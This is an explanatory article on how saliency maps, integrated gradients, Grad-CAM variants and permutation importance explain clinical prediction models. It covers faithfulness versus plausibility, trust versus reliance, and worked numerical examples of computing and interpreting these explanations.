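# Explaining clinical AI with saliency maps, permutation importance and SHAP, and how much trust the explanations support

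## What clinical models predict from, and what explanation and trust mean

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate, for example, the probability that a lesion is malignant or that an infected patient has sepsis. Many of these models are built by machine learning, which means a program fitted them to thousands of past cases rather than a person writing their rules by hand. People use explanation methods to find out which parts of the input moved a model's output. For images, the usual method is the saliency map, a heat map that scores each region by its influence on the output. For named inputs such as age or lactate, two common methods are permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts when the values of one input are shuffled among patients, and SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the inputs.

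Much of the interest in these tools comes from the hope that they will help clinicians know when to trust a model. But "explanation" and "trust" each have several meanings, and conflating those meanings causes much confusion.

### Three kinds of model

An image classifier uses only pixels as input. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, trained three convolutional neural networks (networks that pass an image through many layers of small learned filters) on digitized mammograms. Each network takes one view of a breast and returns a malignancy score. On patients whose images were not used in training, the average AUC was 0.79 (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). Every image contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the networks were distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones, not screening.

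Other models predict from a table of values. Clinicians order the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2024, for patients with a suspected serious infection. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It uses up to 22 values, of which 12 are required (including blood pressure, creatinine and procalcitonin) and ten are optional (including age and lactate). The software displays a probability of sepsis, one of four risk categories, and the data that contributed most to the score. The paper, which the manufacturer led, reports an AUC of 0.82 for sepsis over 6,027 hospital encounters.

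The third kind takes both. *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* describes a version of the ArteraAI Prostate Test that combines one digitized biopsy slide with the patient's age, PSA level, tumour stage and Gleason scores, which are a pathologist's grades of how abnormal the tissue looks. The test then estimates his risk of distant metastasis and how much he would gain from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. The product on the US market may be narrower, because the indications in the authorization letter from the FDA (2025) list only slide images as input, with the physician weighing the other clinical factors alongside the result.

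### Why the predictions are hard to inspect

Anyone with the model file can read every number in it, but the numbers don't correspond to anything a clinician has a name for. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, attribute the opacity of deep networks to their millions of parameters, their many layers of processing and the non-linear route from input to output. A random forest is less opaque, but still hard to follow. A doctor could read one tree as a flowchart, but not hundreds of trees together. A model that takes both slides and blood values is harder to interpret because the two kinds of evidence may interact inside it.

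A model's output is little help in judging whether to trust a prediction, because the model can attach a high probability to a wrong answer. High accuracy isn't enough either, because the model may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The standard example comes from pneumonia detection. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test whether networks' performance carries over from one hospital to another. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, cite that work as evidence that a model relied on hospital-specific artefacts in the images instead of the pathology.

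### Kinds of explanation

An explanation can be local, covering one patient's prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many patients. A saliency map is local. Permutation importance is global, since shuffling a column of data only makes sense with a group of patients. SHAP values are local, but an analyst can pool them over a cohort to produce a global explanation.

People generalize from local explanations, which cover single predictions, to global claims about the model without noticing. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 dataset in which most of the positive radiographs came from one hospital and bore its watermark. Someone who sees a few saliency maps highlight the watermark will conclude that the model uses it wherever it appears, including in images nobody has checked. A global summary over a whole dataset, on the other hand, can miss a shortcut that the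 model uses only occasionally, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out.

Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Model-agnostic methods need only the inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including a vendor's locked one if the vendor lets users run it on altered data. Permutation importance and the general form of SHAP are model-agnostic, although faster versions of SHAP use the structure of trees or networks. Model-specific methods need access to the model's internals. Grad-CAM, the best-known saliency method, requires a convolutional network and access to its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small internal changes.

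### Faithful and plausible

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility (how well it fits what a clinician expects to see) and its faithfulness (how well it reflects what the model does), which are easy to confuse. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires testing the model.

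Pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung, shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on a radiograph, and the same review recounts that some pneumothorax models had learned to rely on the drain. Given a radiograph with both a collapsed lung and a drain, two saliency methods could produce different maps for such a model. One map highlights the drain. A radiologist would find this absurd, since the tube is the treatment, but the map is faithful because painting out the drain lowers the model's score. The other map highlights the edge of the collapsed lung, where the radiologist would have pointed. It is unfaithful, because painting out that edge barely changes the score. The plausible map is more dangerous because it looks just like a faithful map from a sound model.

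*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists image structure, preprocessing and the built-in tendencies of a network's design as possible reasons a map could land on the right spot even if the model ignores that spot. Some experimental evidence also suggests that a map's overlap with a lesion can change without a matching change in its faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI, then trained it again with an added term that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose peak fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Results improved on one of three tests of whether the highlighted pixels drive the output, worsened on another and did not change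 on the third. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so it gives a reason for caution more than evidence of a general rule.

An implausible map is also ambiguous. For pituitary tumours, both of Akter's networks were right more than 94% of the time, but fewer than 13% of the map peaks fell inside the tumour. The networks may have used something else in the image, since earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour predicts its type in this dataset, or the maps may have been poor. Akter and colleagues rightly decline to choose between these explanations, because the evidence doesn't settle which is correct.

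### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's stated or felt willingness to depend on a model, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is how far the clinician's decision moves towards the model's output. On a busy shift, a doctor might ignore a tool they rate highly, and they might follow one they dislike because a protocol requires it. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

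| | Clinician follows the model | Clinician overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the clinician loses a correct output |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error reaches the patient | Appropriate reliance: the clinician catches the error |

Over-reliance counts as automation bias when the available evidence should have led the clinician to reject the output. Jin and colleagues describe how a clinician may reject a correct output because the explanation method produced an unreasonable map, or accept a wrong one because the map looked sensible.

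More trust in a model is not always better, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer for 100 patients and is right about 80. A clinician follows it on 76 of those 80 and on 8 of the 20 errors, so she makes 88 correct decisions (the 76 plus the 12 errors she caught). When the hospital adds a persuasive heat map, she follows the model on 78 of the 80 correct answers and on 14 of the 20 errors. She now agrees with it 92 times instead of 84, but her correct decisions fall to 84. With a different explanation, she might still follow 76 of the correct answers but only 3 of the errors. She would then agree with the model 79 times and make 93 correct decisions. If a questionnaire measured only her confidence in the tool, the heat map could easily score higher than the explanation that led to better decisions.

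The clinician cannot see which row of the table a given patient is in, and people hope an explanation will hint at it. Jin and colleagues call the required property informative plausibility, meaning that explanations should look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. They make truthfulness, their word for faithfulness, a precondition. Without it, a clinician looking at a map learns about the mapping method and perhaps nothing about the prediction.

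### Four purposes

What counts as a good explanation depends on who wants it and what for.

Developers and hospital committees want to find faults in a model. They need faithful explanations over many patients, and an implausible explanation is useful because it can reveal a fault. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), saliency maps suggested that a skin-lesion model was using the dark corners of the photographs. The model had wrongly labelled one lesion a naevus, an ordinary mole, with 0.996 confidence. The dataset was small enough for people to look through the maps, which would be impractical on a large one, according to the paper.

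A clinician checking one prediction needs only a local explanation, for that patient, produced fast enough to fit the work. The same skin-lesion paper proposes that a map clearly highlighting something irrelevant could be a signal to ignore the prediction, but that a map highlighting the lesion does not yet justify it. That seems a sensible default, provided the method is faithful enough for the map to reflect what the model used. If the clinician wants to know how likely the model is to be wrong, a well-validated uncertainty estimate answers that more directly than any heat map.

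Learning about disease is the most ambitious of the four, and even a perfectly faithful explanation is not enough for it. Padmanabhan and colleagues retell a case that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015, in which a risk model had learned to give patients with asthma a lower risk of complications. The model could not account for the aggressive care that such patients typically receive. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the score would have described the model accurately, but using it to guide care would have been disastrous. Such explanations describe associations that the model has learned. A claim about causes needs other evidence, such as a trial or a study designed to separate the effects of the disease from those of its treatment.

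Regulators and patients mostly want other information, such as what goes into a model and when it fails. The FDA's letter on ArteraAI Prostate requires labelling that covers the inputs, how to interpret the outputs and when the device may fail, along with clinical data on its performance. Its special controls do not require a saliency map or a ranking of inputs. In Europe the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, although *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The Act's individual right to an explanation of a decision does not cover medical devices. A patient who asks why a model's result suggests cancer may well be better served by a plain account of what went into the model and how often it is wrong than by a saliency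 map of her breast scan.

### Which methods are in use

The best recent count of explanation methods covers only imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. These studies used 33 different methods a total of 101 times. Grad-CAM appeared most often, in 20 studies, followed by SHAP in 9. LIME and Integrated Gradients appeared in 6 each. LIME fits a simple model around one case, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a reference image and the real one. Counterfactuals, which are altered images that would change the model's answer, appeared in 5. Gradient-based methods made up 45 of the 101 uses.

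Permutation importance does not appear in the list, probably because it ranks named inputs over a group of patients, while these studies mostly showed clinicians single images. The counts are therefore weak evidence about practice with tabular models. They also describe research studies, which may differ from what vendors ship. Where a model takes both images and tabular data, researchers can use a separate method for each. *Multimodal model integrating ultrasound and demographic data* used Grad-CAM for the ultrasound image and SHAP for the patient's background data in a model for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis.

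## How to make and read a saliency map

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM both use the gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. Training a network requires gradients, so every deep-learning library computes them, and anyone who has the model file can produce most of the maps below with a few lines of code. The methods differ in where they take the gradient (at the pixels or deep inside the network) and in how they use it.

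### The plain input gradient

The simplest map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They begin with a model whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image it behaves roughly like one, and the gradient supplies the weights. If S is the score for the class of interest and x(i) is the brightness of pixel i, the saliency of that pixel is

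M(i) = |∂S/∂x(i)|

To compute a saliency map, the analyst runs the image through the network, picks a class, computes the gradient of its score S with respect to the pixels in a single backward pass, and takes absolute values. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value among the colour channels at each pixel. S is the raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall.

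A bright pixel on this map is one where a small change in the image's brightness would change the score a lot, which isn't quite the same as a pixel that produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only reason the output is 1. The map for an image classifier could similarly miss a large, obvious lesion, because once the score has levelled off, small changes to the lesion's pixels no longer affect it.

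The maps are also noisy. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) compare them to white noise and say that in practice the noise makes maps for different classes look alike.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around the flat region by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. They start from a baseline, a reference image that should contain no signal (often a black one), and fade it step by step into the patient's image. At each step they compute the gradient at every pixel. They then average these gradients and multiply the average by how much the pixel changed along the way:

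IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x(i) dα

Here F is the model's output, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's image. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changed by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

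Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means the attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the model's outputs for the patient's image and for the baseline. The analyst can use this property to check the calculation. If the model returns 0.83 for the patient and 0.03 for the baseline, the attributions should sum to about 0.80, and a sum of 0.71 means the path needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference.

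Satisfying completeness doesn't mean the baseline was sensible. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero, which may not be true of a clinical model given a black image. A pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, because x(i) − b(i) is zero. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so with a black baseline the dark space of a pneumothorax can get very little attribution even if the network depends on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines, including the population average, samples from the training data and a blurred image. Each gives a different map because each compares the patient with something else. Making the map with two baselines takes little extra work and shows which attributions depend on that choice.

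The original paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and offers proofs from different sets of axioms. The mathematics is a decent reason to favor the method only for someone who accepts the axioms and the baseline.

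### Grad-CAM, worked by hand

Grad-CAM takes its gradients deep inside the network. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. The procedure has five steps:

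1. Run the image through the network and pick the raw score y of one class.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The average is that map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j), where Aₖ is feature map k and Z is its number of cells.
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ). ReLU is the name of the function that zeroes negatives.
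5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it on top in colour.

Suppose a toy network that detects pneumonia has two feature maps of four cells each. The first has a weight of 0.5, so its pattern counts towards pneumonia. The second has a weight of −0.2, so its pattern counts against pneumonia.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
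| Second feature map | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| First map × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second map × −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| After setting negatives to zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The finished map no longer shows the evidence against pneumonia. The top right cell is blank, even though its value of −0.6 was larger in magnitude than the top left cell's positive value. A reader can't tell from the map whether the blank cell had no effect on the network's prediction or counted against the diagnosis.

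Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because, in photographs of everyday objects, regions with negative values probably belong to other objects, and because the maps located objects less well without this step. But a clinician weighing a diagnosis has more use for the evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe how to map that evidence by flipping the sign of the gradients and running the procedure again. In the example, this gives 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, a map of the evidence against pneumonia that the software can show beside the first map.

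### What the variants change

Draelos and Carin identified a second problem, which the averaging in step 3 causes. A weight of 0.5 could be the average of four different gradients, such as 2.0, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. If the −0.4 belongs to the bottom-right cell, the first pattern lowers the score when it appears there, yet Grad-CAM still makes that cell the brightest. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. The next table uses these four gradients for the first feature map and −0.2 in every cell for the second. It also includes two variants that the following paragraphs explain.

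| Final map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| HiResCAM | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether this matters depends on the network's final layers. Many common designs, such as ResNet and DenseNet, average each feature map just before the final layer. The gradients within each map are then equal, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture. Draelos and Carin prove that if a network instead passes its last feature maps straight into a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM shows the actual terms of the class score, while Grad-CAM may not. With several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to show those terms.

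For two lung abnormalities on chest CT, Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same model and scan. They chose these examples to illustrate the fault, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. In a separate comparison on 250 pairs of everyday photographs and object labels, crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM highlights larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most kinds of object, so a less accurate map can look more plausible.

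*Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the plain average with a weighted one that counts only positive gradients, so that the map can highlight several instances of a finding. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that this weighting adds little beyond dropping the negative gradients. It also reports that some software labelled "Grad-CAM" already drops them. Two hospitals can therefore run "Grad-CAM" on the same model and scan and get different maps.

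In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues give every cell its own weight, equal to its gradient if that is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the method usable in earlier layers, which have finer grids, and maps from several layers are combined into one. The method therefore suits small findings, which is why *VR-FuseNet* (2025), a model for diabetic retinopathy, uses it on photographs of the retina.

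*Score-CAM* (2019) does not use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that dims everything the map does not cover, and runs the masked image through the network. The feature map's weight is the resulting increase in the class score over that of a baseline image. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on this family of methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) say that Score-CAM produces clean maps but takes a lot of computation. A network with 512 feature maps in its last layer needs 512 extra runs for one image, whereas Grad-CAM needs one backward pass. A partly masked scan is also unlike the images the network was trained on, so its score may be hard to interpret.

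### Attention maps

Many newer image models are transformers, which cut the image into patches. Their attention weights record how much information each patch draws from each of the others. Software can overlay these weights on the image, and the result looks just like a saliency map.

Eshghi and colleagues explain that attention shows how patches exchange information, and that a patch can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final decision. Information also travels through connections that bypass attention, and later layers transform it further. A plain attention map is usually the same whichever diagnosis the user asks about. Some methods account for these other routes. One by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which the review describes, traces relevance for a single diagnosis backwards through the attention layers and the bypasses, but it needs full access to the model and code written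 for that model's design. When a vendor shows a heat map from a transformer, it's worth asking whether it is a plain attention map or one that traces relevance for a specific diagnosis.

### Settings that change the picture

The most important choice in making a saliency map is the target class. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the hydrant's lower part and the map for "yellow" covered its cap. The software will draw a map for any class, even one the model scores as very unlikely. In another test, they altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%, and the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the animals. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that clinicians cannot treat a neat map for melanoma as evidence that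 the model gave melanoma a high probability.

It is often useful to know why the model preferred one diagnosis to its closest rival. An analyst can subtract the rival's score from the target's, for example melanoma minus ordinary mole, and make a saliency map of the difference. Eshghi and colleagues report that this method, Finer-CAM, located objects better in photographs of similar birds and cars, and that it works best when the rival looks similar to the target.

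An earlier layer gives a sharper map, but with Grad-CAM the map becomes less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the map changed only slightly between most neighbouring layers, and changed more where the grid size changed.

Enlarging the grid makes the map look smoother than the network's output. The last convolutional layer of VGG has a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On a chest radiograph 35 cm wide, each cell covers 2.5 cm, so the map cannot outline a 6 mm nodule. The soft oval around the nodule comes from interpolation between cells. Each cell also responds to an area of the image wider than its own square, so the map shows even the nodule's position only approximately.

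Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is 1. In the worked example, values of 0.005 and 0.010 would produce the same picture as 0.5 and 1.0. Some region is therefore nearly always red, however weak the evidence, and red on one patient's map can't be compared with red on another's. Using the same scale for every patient solves this, as long as someone chooses the scale before looking at the maps.

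The map then shows only the regions above a chosen threshold. To box an object in a photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of the maximum and drew the box around the largest connected patch. In the worked example, a 15% threshold keeps both positive cells, while a 60% threshold keeps only the bottom-right one.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report them with the map. For a saliency map in a report or a patient's record, a short caption would be enough if it gave the method, the target class and its probability, the layer or baseline, the colour scale and the threshold.

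### What a map leaves out

A saliency map gives a location but doesn't identify which property of that location mattered, such as its density, its texture or the sharpness of its edge. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps could not show that the network was using gender, but they led the researchers to infer it and test the idea. The researchers counted the people in the pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

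Saliency maps also often fail to show whether a region raises or lowers the class score. The plain gradient map takes absolute values, which hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, and Grad-CAM drops the regions that count against the class. Integrated gradients keep the sign, if the software displays it. In a map for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive pixels green and negative ones red. The rims of the lesions were positive and their centres negative, so they concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary, whereas a single-colour map would have shown only that the lesions mattered.

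Interactions are harder to recover. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, integrated gradients, does not address them, and one of their examples shows the consequence. The model in that example outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input and none to the second, although the output would have stayed at 0 if either input had.

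A saliency map can miss the same kind of dependence when a model reads both a scan and a clinical history. The software computes the map with the patient's history fixed at its actual values. If the model gives an opacity more weight when the patient has a fever, the map for a feverish patient highlights the opacity but doesn't show that the fever increased its weight. An analyst can check for such an effect by changing the recorded temperature and recomputing the map.

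Finally, each map covers only one image. To study how often a pneumothorax model relies on the chest drain, a researcher needs maps for many patients and a rule, fixed in advance, for when a map counts as highlighting the drain. Even then, the count would show only how often the maps highlighted the drain. Measuring how much the model's accuracy depends on the drain would take an experiment that changes the input across a group of patients.

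## How to measure permutation importance on patient data

Permutation importance goes back to Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), which used it to find which variables mattered in a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Breiman trained each tree on a random sample of the cases. He then shuffled one variable's values among the cases left out, ran those cases through the tree, and reported the percentage by which the forest's errors rose. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the finished model instead of the inputs to each tree, so their version works for any model.

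### The calculation

1. Run the fitted model on patients it did not learn from, and compute a score s, such as the AUC.
2. Shuffle one column, for example lactate, among the patients. Leave every other column and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered table, without retraining it, and compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times with fresh shuffles, and subtract the average score from s.
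5. Restore the column and move on to the next one.

For variable j, with s(j,k) as the score after shuffle k, the importance is

PI(j) = s − (1/K) Σₖ s(j,k)

Shuffling leaves the distribution of lactate values unchanged but breaks their link with the outcome. If the metric is an error, where lower is better, the analyst reverses the subtraction. Fisher and colleagues mainly use a ratio, the error after shuffling divided by the error before, so 2 means the error doubled and 1 means it did not change. The ratio and the difference rank variables identically within one model but may rank them differently across models. For example, an error that rises from 0.02 to 0.04 has a larger ratio but a smaller difference than one that rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

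Take six patients, three of whom are sick.

| Patient | Model's score with real lactate | Score after one shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sick | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sick | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Well | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Well | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Well | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The AUC is the share of sick-well pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score. With real lactate, the model ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUC is 8/9. The one error is that the well patient at 0.6 ranks above the sick patient at 0.4. After the shuffle, the sick patient at 0.3 falls below two well patients, so the AUC is 7/9, a drop of 1/9, or 0.11.

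That number depends on the random shuffle. Six lactate values have 720 possible orders, including the original. Suppose a second shuffle gives an AUC of 9/9 and a third gives 4/9. The three drops are then 0.11, −0.11 and 0.44, with an average of 0.15. Someone who ran only the second shuffle would conclude that lactate makes the model worse.

When error is calculated separately for each patient, Fisher and colleagues remove this luck by giving every patient the lactate value of every other patient in turn. Six patients need 30 combinations, but 6,000 need about 36 million, so they also offer a version that needs less computation and swaps values between two halves of the sample. Their formula does not directly fit the AUC, which compares patients with each other, so repeated shuffling is simpler for that measure.

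An importance of 0.15 doesn't show whether high lactate raises or lowers the predicted risk, or at what level it starts to matter, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out about importance scores in general. The importances also don't have to add up to the model's score. In an example from *Permutation feature importance*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, the model's score is 0.356 but the top four importances add up to 0.524. The sum can exceed the model's score because shuffling a variable adds misleading values as well as removing information, and because an interaction between two variables counts towards the importance of both.

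### Which patients and which metric

The software accepts either training or held-out patients. Held-out patients are usually the better choice because they show which variables help the model generalize, as scikit-learn's documentation notes. If a model has memorized chance patterns in its training data, its accuracy on that data will fall when any variable it used for memorizing is shuffled. A model can perform much better on training patients than on held-out ones. One model in *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026) had an AUC of 0.97 on its training patients and 0.82 on test patients. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can be enough when the sample is large relative to the complexity of the models, but it is hard to show that a large network meets this condition.

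Many tree-based models also have a built-in "feature importance", which adds up how much each variable helped to separate the classes during training. According to the scikit-learn documentation, this measure strongly favours variables with many distinct values, such as laboratory results, over yes-or-no variables. A chart labelled "feature importance" could show either this measure or permutation importance, so it's worth checking which.

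The choice of metric matters most when few patients have the disease. In the ovarian cancer data, 0.66% of the women were cases, so a model that called everyone well would be 99.3% accurate, and shuffling a variable could hardly change that. AUC avoids this problem but can make clinically important changes look small. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are sick, and 10 well patients score above all of them. If shuffling a variable raises the number of well patients scoring above the sick ones to 50, AUC drops only from 0.99 to 0.95, but a clinician who wanted to catch all 10 sick patients would have to check 60 people instead of 20.

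The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is more sensitive to this kind of change, because precision is the share of flagged patients who are really sick. Hossain, Arka and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Classifiers for Predicting Reported Antibiotic Treatment*, used it for a model that predicts whether a young child with a recent fever or cough received antibiotics. They shuffled each variable among 12,000 held-out children. The child's age came first, with a drop of 0.018, followed by breastfeeding category at 0.013 and the mother's education at 0.012. (SHAP gave a different order.)

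The model's AUPRC was only 0.343, and guessing would have scored about 0.309, so the drop for age, though small, equals about half of the model's gain over guessing. The small gain is a more serious problem because, according to the scikit-learn documentation, a variable with low importance in a poor model could be very important in a good one. The documentation recommends checking the model's performance before computing importances. On these data, a low score for household wealth is weak evidence that wealth doesn't help to predict antibiotic use.

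### Repeats, intervals and repeated records

Debian's version of scikit-learn shuffles each variable five times by default. The library's example uses 30 shuffles and lists only variables whose mean importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. The only drawback of more shuffles is computing time, so there is little reason to stop at five for a table of clinical variables.

The standard deviation over shuffles measures only the variation caused by shuffling. It doesn't include the variation from which patients were in the test set, and a thousand shuffles of the same 200 patients won't reduce that. To include it, the analyst can resample patients from the test set with replacement several hundred times and repeat the whole calculation on each sample. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval for each feature's importance in this model. The interval doesn't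 cover how the ranking would change if someone retrained the model.

When a patient has several records, the analyst should resample whole patients, because ten admissions of one person carry less information than one admission each from ten people. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues resampled whole countries to get intervals for their models' performance.

The analyst should also shuffle values between patients rather than between rows. If the software shuffles sex row by row, the same person can be male at one admission and female at the next. Row-by-row shuffling can also give a patient a value from another of their own admissions, which preserves some of the information and makes the variable look less important than it is. For a fixed characteristic such as sex, the analyst can assign one patient's value to all of another patient's rows. For a measurement that changes over time, the analyst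 can swap whole series between patients with similar numbers of records.

### Measurements that stand in for each other

Suppose a hospital records lactate twice, once in the laboratory and once on a bedside analyser, and the two values always agree. The outcome is a severity score equal to lactate plus random noise, with lactate scaled to a variance of 1. Model A uses only the laboratory value, while Model B uses the average of both. The two models give identical predictions for every real patient, but their permutation importances differ.

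| Rise in mean squared error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the laboratory value | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle the bedside value | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle both together, as a pair | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffle the laboratory value only among patients with the same bedside value | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the laboratory value and refit | 0 | 0 |
| Drop both and refit | 1 | 1 |

In model B, permuting one lactate value gives a quarter of the importance of permuting both together, because the model can still use the other value. A reader of the ranking could easily conclude that lactate hardly matters.

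Correlated variables can also look important. When Breiman shuffled each variable in a diabetes dataset, variable 2 ranked first and variable 8 second. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, whereas adding variable 6, which ranked third, instead reduced it to 26.4%. Variable 8 was nearly redundant because it carried some of the same information as variable 2, but the original forest had used both, so shuffling either one increased its error.

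The remedies in the table measure different things. Grouped permutation moves several columns together, so each patient receives another patient's values for the whole group. A group can also be a whole image. Grouped permutation measures how much the model depends on the group, which is usually what a clinician means when asking whether "lactate" or "kidney function" matters. Someone has to define the groups, preferably before seeing the results.

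Conditional permutation shuffles a variable only among patients with similar values of the related variables. Fisher and colleagues describe the resulting score as the model's reliance on information in that variable that the others cannot supply. A variable can therefore score zero even when the model uses it heavily, as in model A. The method needs enough similar patients to shuffle among, or a second model that predicts the variable from the others.

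Dropping a variable and refitting shows whether a hospital could stop collecting a test and train a replacement model without losing accuracy. It compares two models, so, as Fisher and colleagues point out, it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. In the table, dropping both lactate values lowers performance less than shuffling both, because the refitted model defaults to the average severity, while the old model uses another patient's lactate as if it were the patient's own.

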